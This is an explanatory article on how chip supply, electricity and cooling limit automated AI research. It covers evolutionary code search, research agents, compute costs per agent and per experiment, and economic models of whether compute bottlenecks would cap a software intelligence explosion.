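# Chip fabrication, power and cooling as limits on automated AI research

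## Automated AI research and the hardware it runs on

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI systems, with little or no human labour per task. Such a system might propose a change to a training method, write the code, run a test and use the result to decide what to try next. A computer can copy a program in seconds, and a programmer can rewrite one in an afternoon, but the chips that run it come from specialised factories, draw electricity on the scale of a city, and sit in buildings that take a long time to construct. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates in *AI data centers* that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very quick for construction of that size. Once automated research worked well, the speed of AI progress would depend a good deal on whether it was limited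 by how fast software can be improved or by how fast factories and power stations can be built.

Automated research takes two main forms. One is evolutionary search, in which a language model, an AI system that produces text and code, proposes variants of a program. A separate piece of software, the evaluator, runs and scores each variant, and the best ones go back to the model as the starting point for the next round. This works only where software can do the scoring. If the program multiplies matrices, for example, the evaluator can check that the answers are right and then score each variant by its running time.

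A research agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a code editor and a cluster of chips. It works through a research task in steps, reading earlier results, writing and launching an experiment, inspecting the output and choosing what to do next. The task does not need to come with a score, so agents can work on a wider range of problems, but it is harder to tell whether they have made progress. The two forms mix in practice, since an agent can set up an evolutionary search as one of its steps.

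AI companies already use agents heavily. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month as of October 2026. This measure is a poor guide to how much research the agents finish, but it tracks how much they consume, which is what matters for hardware.

### Units of computing and power

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one of these calculations each second, the job would take about 400 million years. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Researchers use "compute"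 loosely to mean both the work and the capacity to do it.

AI chips differ so much in speed that their number is a poor measure of total computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this figure by dividing the peak number of operations per second that a chip can perform on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

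AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of forecasts about the near future of AI, defines the unit a little differently. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which gives the H100 a score of about 15,800 trillion. Dividing this by eight bits gives roughly 2,000 trillion (2 × 10¹⁵) operations per second, so the two definitions are equivalent for 8-bit work.

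Either way, the H100e unit is based on chips' rated specifications. A chip performs below its rated peak when it has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips. This gap is especially important for research agents. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A count in H100e would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

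Electrical power, the rate of energy use, is measured in watts. A device that draws one watt for an hour uses one watt-hour of energy. Epoch AI's sales table lists the H100 at 700 watts and Nvidia's later B200 at 1,200. An H100 running at its full rating for a day would use 16.8 kilowatt-hours, more than half the daily use that Ostrovsky gives for an average American household. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average.

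### What AI companies do with compute

A developer's chips do one of three jobs at any moment. Some carry out a final training run, which produces the model the company releases. Others run experiments, including small trial models, tests of new methods, and attempts that fail. The rest do inference, which means running a trained model to answer a customer's question or drive a research agent.

Final training runs use a modest part of AI developers' compute, though they get most of the public attention. Ostrovsky estimates that final training took less than a quarter of the compute that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on research and development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference. If final training took the same share of OpenAI's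 research and development compute that year, it used less than an eighth of the company's total. This figure combines estimates from different years, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

An automated research agent uses inference compute while it reads, plans and writes code, and experiment compute when it tests an idea. A company with a given number of chips has to divide them between these two uses and serving paying customers. Competition for compute was sharp in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* notes that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply that month.

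### From chips and electricity to work done

A simple identity connects the hardware to the research:

work done (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time

If 100,000 H100s achieve 30% of their peak speed, together they perform 100,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days. Twice as many chips would finish it in half the time if they worked together as efficiently.

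Better software can raise the share of peak performance that chips achieve, but only to 100%, so the largest possible gain from a starting point of 30% is a factor of 3.3. Any larger contribution from software has to come from methods that reach the same result with fewer FLOP, which the identity does not include. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates on an unchanged stock of chips, would depend mainly on such methods.

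The first term is where the physical world enters. A chip does no work until a factory has made it, a power supply feeds it and a cooling system carries away its heat, and practically all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat. The number of chips at work therefore cannot be larger than the smallest of three numbers:

chips at work ≤ min (chips delivered, chips that the power supply can run, chips that the cooling can serve)

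Servers, networking and cooling also draw power, so a power supply can run fewer chips than the chips' rated power alone would suggest. Epoch AI estimates a whole site's demand by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, based on a data centre with one recent type of Nvidia server. In its chip sales documentation it says "roughly twice", so the factor is uncertain by perhaps a quarter. Ostrovsky's statement that the chips receive less than half of a data centre's power fits the higher factor better.

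With the factor of 2.5, an H100 needs 1,750 watts of site power, so one gigawatt can run about 570,000 of them. A B200 needs 3,000 watts, so the same gigawatt can run only about 333,000. But each B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so together they provide about 840,000 H100e, nearly 50% more from the same electricity. New chip designs can therefore ease a power shortage if factories can make enough of the chips.

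### Binding constraints, lead times, stock and flow

A bakery has one oven, three bakers and plenty of flour. The oven runs all morning, and the bakers wait for it. A fourth baker or more flour would add hardly any bread. The oven is the binding constraint, which is the input whose shortage limits total output at that moment, so that more of any other input adds little. The owner orders a second oven, which arrives eight weeks later. Those eight weeks are the lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. Once the new oven is running, the bakers may turn out to be the constraint.

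An AI company with more ideas than it can test will gain little from further ideas, whether from people or agents, until it gets more compute or learns to test ideas with less. The wait for more compute depends on what is missing. If the chips have already arrived, the wait can be short. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year. If the building does not exist yet, the wait is much longer. The main constraint over a few weeks may therefore differ from the main constraint over several years.

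The stock of AI chips, meaning all the chips in place on a given date, limits how much computing anyone can do that day. The flow, meaning the number of new chips that arrive in a year, limits how fast the stock can grow. In most industries a year's flow is small compared with the stock, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year must have come from chips less than a year old. If production had stopped, growth would have stopped almost at once, though the existing chips would have kept working, probably for several years.

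Even when the world's stock of chips is fixed, a developer with money can expand its own supply by renting chips that another company was using. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, which xAI had built for its own models.

### The present scale

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (H100e), but not all of them were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running on that date if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. The sales estimates are also uncertain, with most of the 90% intervals for individual chips spanning a factor of about two.

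Growth of 2.6 times a year, the rate Epoch AI gave for computing capacity in November 2026, would put cumulative sales between 40 and 50 million H100e by autumn 2026. This is an extrapolation, but one supplier's shipments make it easy to believe. Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

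Only part of this capacity belongs to the companies most likely to automate AI research. Epoch AI's central estimates are that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they had about 6 million, or under 40% of the 16 million in use worldwide. If OpenAI still split its computing evenly between research and inference in December, its research side had roughly 900,000 H100e, which is a more realistic starting point for a single company's research programme than the world total.

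Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW of power, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by their rated watts and then by the factor of 2.5. This assumes that every chip was installed and running at full power at the same time, so actual consumption was lower. If 16 million of the 20 million H100e were installed, the same method gives about 24 GW. Ostrovsky cautiously puts the figure for mid-2026 at "tens of gigawatts".

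The largest AI data centre can now draw about as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 MW, excluding cooling. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is second at 946 MW. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, share an owner or operator, and run specialised AI hardware.

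That same month, however, Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the largest in the world by computing capacity. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI had projected that it would have 1.1 million H100e from July. The chips probably explain the reversal. New Carlisle was filled with Amazon's Trainium2, which needs about 740 watts for each H100e of capacity, while a B200 needs about 475, based on the figures in Epoch AI's sales table.

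## What evolutionary search and research agents spend compute on

Evolutionary search spends compute on a language model that writes programs and on the tests that score them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. Its user supplies a working first version of a program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores for any candidate. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

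1. A sampler picks one earlier program as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit to the parent, usually by quoting a block of code and writing its replacement.
3. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
4. The new program enters a database together with its scores.
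5. The sampler picks again from the enlarged database, and the next round begins.

AlphaEvolve samples from a varied set of programs, because a sampler that always picked the best program so far would tend to get stuck on small variations of it. A common way to keep this variety is to divide the programs into "islands" that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange members.

Compute costs don't include the user's work, which can be extensive. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer the system towards valid solutions.

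### The cost of a search

If a search tries N programs, its cost is:

total cost = N × (cost of a proposal + cost of an evaluation)

The compute needed for a proposal depends on the size of the language model and on how many tokens it reads and writes. A proposal for which the model writes 15,000 tokens is at the low end of what *AgenticEvolve* (2026) measured for OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, running on a DeepSeek model. Figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) imply that a recent Nvidia chip running a large open model produces about 1,800 output tokens per second if the model reads 25 tokens for each one it writes. At that rate, the proposal would take about 8.5 seconds on one such chip, or roughly 20 seconds on an H100.

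The compute needed for an evaluation varies far more than the compute needed for a proposal. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Checking and timing one might take 10 seconds on an H100. At 20 H100-seconds per proposal, a search over 1,000 kernels then takes 1,000 × (20 + 10) = 30,000 H100-seconds, or about eight hours on one chip, with two thirds of that time spent on proposals.

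In other searches, each evaluation is a training run. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) used their open-source system, *ShinkaEvolve*, to improve the training of mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of the model's many sub-networks process each token. To test each idea, they trained a small model from scratch on 2 billion tokens, with 82 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) active for each token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so one evaluation took at least 6 × 82 million × 2 billion, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would need about 27 minutes for this. Lange and colleagues stopped the search after 30 iterations because of the expense.

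| | Kernel search | Small training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (H100-seconds) | 20 | 20 |
| Evaluation (H100-seconds) | 10 | 1,640 |
| Programs tried | 1,000 | 30 |
| Total (H100-hours) | 8 | 14 |
| Share spent on evaluation | 33% | 99% |

The training search uses more compute than the kernel search and tries 3% as many ideas. Its results also need more testing afterwards, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. Lange and colleagues checked their result on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which they trained three times on nearly 30 billion tokens. If that model, like the small one, used about 15% of its parameters for each token, the three runs together took around seven times as much compute as the whole search.

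A leading AI company would want to test its ideas at a much larger scale. An experiment at 1% of the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five hours. With experiments that large, the company could use thousands of times more compute generating each proposal with little effect on the total.

Evaluation can also consist of running a language model. In another ShinkaEvolve experiment, each candidate was a procedure for solving competition mathematics problems with up to 10 queries to a model per problem. Lange and colleagues ran each candidate three times on 30 problems, which took up to 900 queries per candidate. So a search that spends nearly all its compute on evaluation can still consist almost entirely of inference.

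Evolutionary search systems can reduce the average compute they spend evaluating each candidate. AlphaEvolve can run a candidate on easy tests first and go on to tests that need more compute only if the early scores are promising. ShinkaEvolve compares each proposal with earlier programs before running it. If it is nearly identical to one of them, a language model checks whether the difference matters, and if it doesn't, the system can discard the proposal without running it.

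### Samples and results since 2023

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, needed about a million samples for its results. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) typically used 15 copies of a fast language model to write programs and 150 evaluators to test them. The evaluators ran on ordinary processors and fitted on five servers. If each test took a minute, they would finish a million in under five days. FunSearch's best-known result was a cap set, a collection of grid points with no three on a line. It had 512 points in eight dimensions, more than any found by earlier methods.

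AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples, fewer than FunSearch. It used stronger language models and gave them much more information in each prompt. Because it had fewer programs to test, it could use more compute on each one. FunSearch could only handle problems with tests of up to 20 minutes on a single processor, while Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per evaluation feasible for AlphaEvolve.

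Google used AlphaEvolve to find a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and the new rule leaves fewer machines in that state. Measurements after deployment showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of computing resources across Google's whole fleet, not just its AI chips.

Another search made a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. On a training run that occupies 100,000 H100s for 19 days, 1% is about 460,000 H100-hours. The kernel search in the table used eight H100-hours, so even a search that used thousands of times more compute would use less than it saved on one such run. The Gemini search also took days, while engineers had needed "several months" according to Novikov and colleagues, or "weeks" according to Google DeepMind's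 announcement (2025).

AlphaEvolve also made a widely used kernel for attention, a core operation in language models, 32% faster in one configuration. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, though standard chip-design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve was in regular use for TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for managing cache memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind presumably chose these examples from its successes, and it gives no sample counts or costs for them.

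ShinkaEvolve reduced the number of samples further on at least one problem. It beat AlphaEvolve's solution within 150 samples on the task of packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. It is unclear how far this generalises. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a rival open-source system that outperformed both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budget, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine.

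The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies evolutionary search to a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It started with a simple agent and ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new version. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. When the original agent made all the changes, instead of the improved versions, progress tapered off quickly.

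One run of Zhang and colleagues' system took about two weeks to try only 80 agents, because evaluating each agent meant having it work on a series of programming tasks. They started each agent on 10 tasks, gave another 50 to those that could still edit code, and tested only the strongest on 200. The language model inside the agents stayed the same throughout. Such a system could in principle also rewrite the code that trains the model, but they left that for later work, partly because training takes so much compute.

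Later systems allow more of the process to change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

Several systems from 2026 use more compute on each proposal. In *AVO* (2026), a coding agent replaces the single request to a language model. The agent reads documentation, edits the kernel, compiles it, examines its performance and keeps a record of earlier attempts. The extra compute is worthwhile if the agent avoids enough failed evaluations or finds ideas that a single request would miss.

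AgenticEvolve also uses an agent that designs and runs its own experiments during the search. Its language model costs averaged at most $4.50 per run on tasks that involved designing problem-solving rules. This was several times the cost of a version without the experiments, and the extra money was better spent on experiments for some tasks and on a longer search for others. For the same money, AgenticEvolve produced better programs than OpenEvolve with two of the three language models tested.

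Recent agents can also compete with expert engineers at writing kernels, but where they win, the margins are small. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports attention kernels that were 1.10 times as fast as the best available alternative on Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 1.07 times as fast on the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia's own software was still faster for some common jobs on Blackwell. Gains of this size are useful on a large fleet, but they are much smaller than the repeated doublings that a software intelligence explosion would require.

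### Returns to more samples

Drawing more samples from the same starting point brings rapidly diminishing returns. If the scores of independent attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 attempts will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousand times more compute therefore increases the best score's distance above the average by only about half.

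Evolutionary search does better because later attempts build on earlier ones. Lange and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the parent program. Starting from the original program every time gave the worst results. Always using the best program so far worked well at first but soon stalled, while choosing a mixture of strong and little-used parents kept producing improvements. But the circle-packing search made its largest gains early and spent its later rounds on refinements. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did significantly worse without evolution on both problems they tested.

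None of these experiments gives a general formula for how much ten times more samples would improve results. The fall from a million samples to a few hundred came from better language models and better selection, and the problems were different, so it doesn't measure the benefit of more samples either. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving the agent.

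Building on earlier results has a cost in time. A program in the tenth round depends on a parent whose score was unknown until the ninth, so the rounds have to happen in order:

time ≥ number of successive rounds × (time to propose + time to evaluate)

Extra chips let a search try more programs in each round, but they don't remove the wait between rounds. At 35 tokens per second, a typical speed for large models, a proposal of 15,000 tokens takes about seven minutes to write. It uses only a few seconds of chip time because the chips serve many requests at once.

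The evaluation can take much longer. One of AlphaEvolve's searches led to a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method that worked in this setting needed 49. Reaching the new algorithms took 15 successive changes to the starting program. If every evaluation had taken 100 hours on one machine, those 15 steps would have taken about two months. Dividing each evaluation among 100 machines would have cut that to 17 hours.

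Many mathematical searches are easy to split across machines because each machine can start from a different random point. A training run is harder to split because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. More chips can shorten each step, but only up to a point. A company with abundant chips may therefore run many training experiments at once and still wait days to learn what to try next.

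### Research agents inside AI companies

Research agents do not follow a fixed loop, so their compute use is harder to break down, though the total is easier to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time) for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

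OpenAI distinguishes these measures of activity from research progress. Agents still did very little of the high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent-workday is therefore not equivalent to a researcher's workday.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026, though OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown too. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

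A research organisation can readily find uses for spare chips. That same month, after OpenAI tightened its security rules for Astra, its newest model, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models' use of chips for the same kind of work rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, evidently because researchers had other experiments waiting.

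### How many agents a gigawatt can run

The number of agents a stock of chips can support depends on how fast the chips produce tokens. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this for the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity and filled about 48,000 racks of 72 chips each. Epoch AI assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

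Inference has two stages. The chips first process the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, and this stage is limited mainly by how fast they can calculate. They then generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they have to fetch the model's parameters and stored results for the conversation so far from memory, so this stage is limited mainly by how fast they can move data.

One fetch of the parameters can serve many users. In Epoch AI's example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Before allowing for various inefficiencies, a rack serving B users at once needs:

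time in milliseconds ≈ max (1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The first term is the time spent calculating and the second is the time spent moving data, and the two can overlap. The 869 milliseconds come mostly from reading the parameters a thousand times, once for each token of the answer. With few users, this fixed time is most of the total, so adding users produces more tokens in little extra time. The two terms are equal at about 870 users, and beyond that, adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

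Long prompts make generating text much slower, because the chips must fetch more stored data for each user and do more calculation for each new token. Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 real tests and then estimated the world's output for three prompt lengths. In its estimate, the same chips produce a fortieth as much at the longest length, 128,000 tokens, as at 8,000. Agents tend to work with long prompts, since they keep the code they have read and the results of their earlier steps in the prompt.

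At the longest prompt length, the chips produce 500 million tokens per second, or about 10,400 per rack. If each agent writes 35 tokens per second without pause, a rack can run roughly 300 agents. The power each rack needs depends on the data centre's power usage effectiveness, which is its total power draw divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. If that ratio is 1.2 and a rack draws 132 kilowatts, each rack needs 158 kilowatts in all, and a gigawatt can supply about 6,300 racks.

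| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output of all 48,000 racks (tokens per second) | Agents per rack | Agents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 11,900 | 75 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3,600 | 23 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 300 | 1.9 million |

The bottom row best fits research agents on long tasks, but two million agents per gigawatt is still a rough figure. It could be too low because Epoch AI treats each request as a fresh start, while a real system can reuse much of its work from the previous prompt. Agents also write nothing while they wait for experiments to finish, which frees capacity for other agents. The figure could be too high because the best private models may be larger than Kimi K2.6. A higher power estimate would also reduce it. Multiplying the chips' rated watts by 2.5, as Epoch AI does for whole sites, gives 216 kilowatts per rack and about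 1.4 million agents per gigawatt.

OpenAI's spending provides a rough check. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average across researchers is at least $940. Dividing by 3.1 gives about $300 per agent-workday. An agent writing 35 tokens per second produces a million tokens in eight hours. If it reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, that would cost about $60 at Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's agents seem to cost at least five times as much. Much longer prompts would explain most of the gap, which favours the bottom row, but higher prices or faster output could also explain it.

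### Supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4 times a year. Its November estimate for agents in particular was 4.6 times. Demand was growing faster. Token use had been growing about tenfold a year at Google and, according to a separate estimate, across all providers.

Demand is much harder to measure than supply. Epoch AI extrapolated from the heavy use of coding agents at Apple and Meta to all software engineers who use AI daily, and estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the Blackwell chips could supply 6 billion. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, that surplus would disappear in between five months and three years. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the upper estimate of demand was already eight times the supply.

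A shortage on this scale would raise prices and push some users towards smaller models, so demand would not far exceed supply. Better software could also produce useful answers with fewer or cheaper tokens.

### Agents and their experiments

At 300 agents to a rack, each agent occupies about a quarter of a chip, or 0.6 H100e. An agent's experiments therefore use more hardware than the agent itself if they keep more than a quarter of a chip busy on average. This threshold is low, since the small training run in the ShinkaEvolve search, which would take an H100 about 27 minutes, uses as much hardware as 45 minutes of an agent's time. One of the larger runs that checked the result would use as much as about 55 hours of an agent's time.

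Experiments close to the scale of a leading model use far more compute than the agents running them. A company running 30,000 agents at once would need about 100 racks, drawing around 16 megawatts. A single experiment of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% of a frontier training run, would use as much hardware time as all 30,000 agents use in a day.

Ostrovsky estimates that final training takes less than a quarter of companies' research compute, which would leave more than three quarters for experiments and other research work. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would be at least 675,000 H100e. The 100 racks for 30,000 agents provide about 18,000 H100e. Even if each agent needed five times as much hardware as estimated here, the agents would use less than a seventh of the compute left after final training.

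AI researchers expect experiments to remain the larger problem. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading companies about a scenario of full automation in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, replaced each employee. Forethought concluded from the interviews that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. How far the extra thinking could make up for a shortage of experiments is more disputed.

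The split between running the agent's model and running experiments depends on the type of research. An agent that improves kernels can test its ideas in seconds, so most of its hardware is used for running its model, whereas an agent that improves training methods needs training runs to test its ideas. When the goal is a better agent, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the experiments consist of running agents.

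Rapid growth in agent use could also shift compute away from experiments. If agents began with 2% of a fixed stock of research chips and their share doubled every month, as agent use at OpenAI was doing, they would reach 64% after five months, leaving far fewer chips to test their ideas.

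## How far research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips

If no new AI chips became available after today, people and AI agents could still find research methods that get more out of the existing hardware. How much faster AI would then improve depends on how well extra thinking can make up for the lack of new chips.

People in this debate often conflate three questions. The first is whether automation speeds up progress at all, say from one year's worth of improvement per year to five. The second is whether the pace then keeps rising with no extra chips or people. The third is how far improvement goes before it stalls. These questions can have different answers. For example, a company might work five times faster and stay at that speed for a decade, or it might accelerate every month and run out of improvements within months.

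### A formula for the pace of research

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe production from two inputs. For AI research it reads:

pace = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)

K is research compute and L is research labour, human or automated. Both are multiples of today's level, so K = 1 and L = 1 give today's pace of 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution instead, which equals 1 / (1 − r). If r is below zero, the elasticity is below 1, and a fixed amount of compute caps the pace however much labour is added.

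With a = 0.5, r = −0.2 and compute held at 1, ten times the labour makes the labour term 10^−0.2, or 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is 0.815, and 0.815^−5 is 2.8, so research goes 2.8 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 0.5^−5, or 32 times.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
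|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of r changes the result by less than a factor of two for the first tenfold increase in labour, but by a factor of 16 for a thousandfold increase.

The ceiling depends just as much on the weight a, which gets less attention. With r = −0.2, the ceiling is 411 if a is 0.3 and only 6 if a is 0.7. For a company that spends efficiently, a equals compute's share of the research budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same split held for research as a whole, a would be about two thirds and the ceiling would be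 7.6.

A large AI company could come close to a thousandfold increase in research labour if agents could do a researcher's whole job, which they could not in 2026. A tenth of OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 was about 90,000 H100e, enough to run 150,000 agents at 0.6 H100e each. Suppose the company employs 1,000 human researchers and each agent works as well as one of them, but for 168 hours a week instead of 40. The agents then supply about 630 times as much labour as the humans, while the compute left for experiments falls to 90% of its previous level. With a = 0.5, research goes 8.7 times as fast if r is −0.2, 4.3 times if r is −0.4 and 1.8 times if r is −1.

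### The argument that compute blocks an explosion

Machine learning research relies on experiments, which take compute. A company can plan its runs better, but once it has eliminated the waste, adding researchers only lengthens the queue for chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so the same number of experiments yields less progress each year.

Epoch AI quantified this argument using an estimate from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7 (an r of about −0.4). It argued that with a figure like that, a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He could not tell exactly where the "tenfold" came from, but he accepts that r = −0.4 would cap the pace at about six times today's. He reports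 that economists' estimates of r run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that an explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks, which he defines as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. Effective compute counts gains in software efficiency as extra chips, so halving the FLOP needed for the same result doubles effective compute.

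This definition is demanding. If software efficiency triples each year, a common estimate, a 100,000-fold gain takes about ten and a half years at today's pace. Achieving it in one year would require research to average more than ten times that pace. At r = −0.4, no amount of labour would be enough. At r = −0.2, about a thousand times today's labour would be enough if ideas did not get harder to find along the way, but they almost certainly would.

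### Davidson's replies

Some of Davidson's replies concern the manufacturing estimates themselves. Economists struggle to separate the effect of labour from everything else that changes in a factory, and the ratio of labour to capital in their data typically varies by a factor of about two. He calls it "heroic" to apply the result to a thousandfold change. He is right, but these problems make r uncertain in both directions, so the true value behind an estimate of −0.4 could be −0.1 or −1.

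He also points out that estimates over longer periods are closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms that suddenly have many more workers can't use them well at first, but reorganise production over time. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. The comparison is imperfect because a factory that reorganises also buys different machines, and here the hardware is fixed. AI chips are flexible, though, and a company can change its experiments by rewriting software. Davidson's argument probably justifies a higher r than the short-run estimates, but it is weak evidence that r is zero.

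Manufacturing data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times. In the formula, a sixfold gain takes a hundred times as much ordinary labour at r = −0.2, and at r = −0.4 no amount is enough. If the guess is roughly right, better researchers contribute much that additional ordinary researchers would not, presumably because they choose better experiments. But eight guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence.

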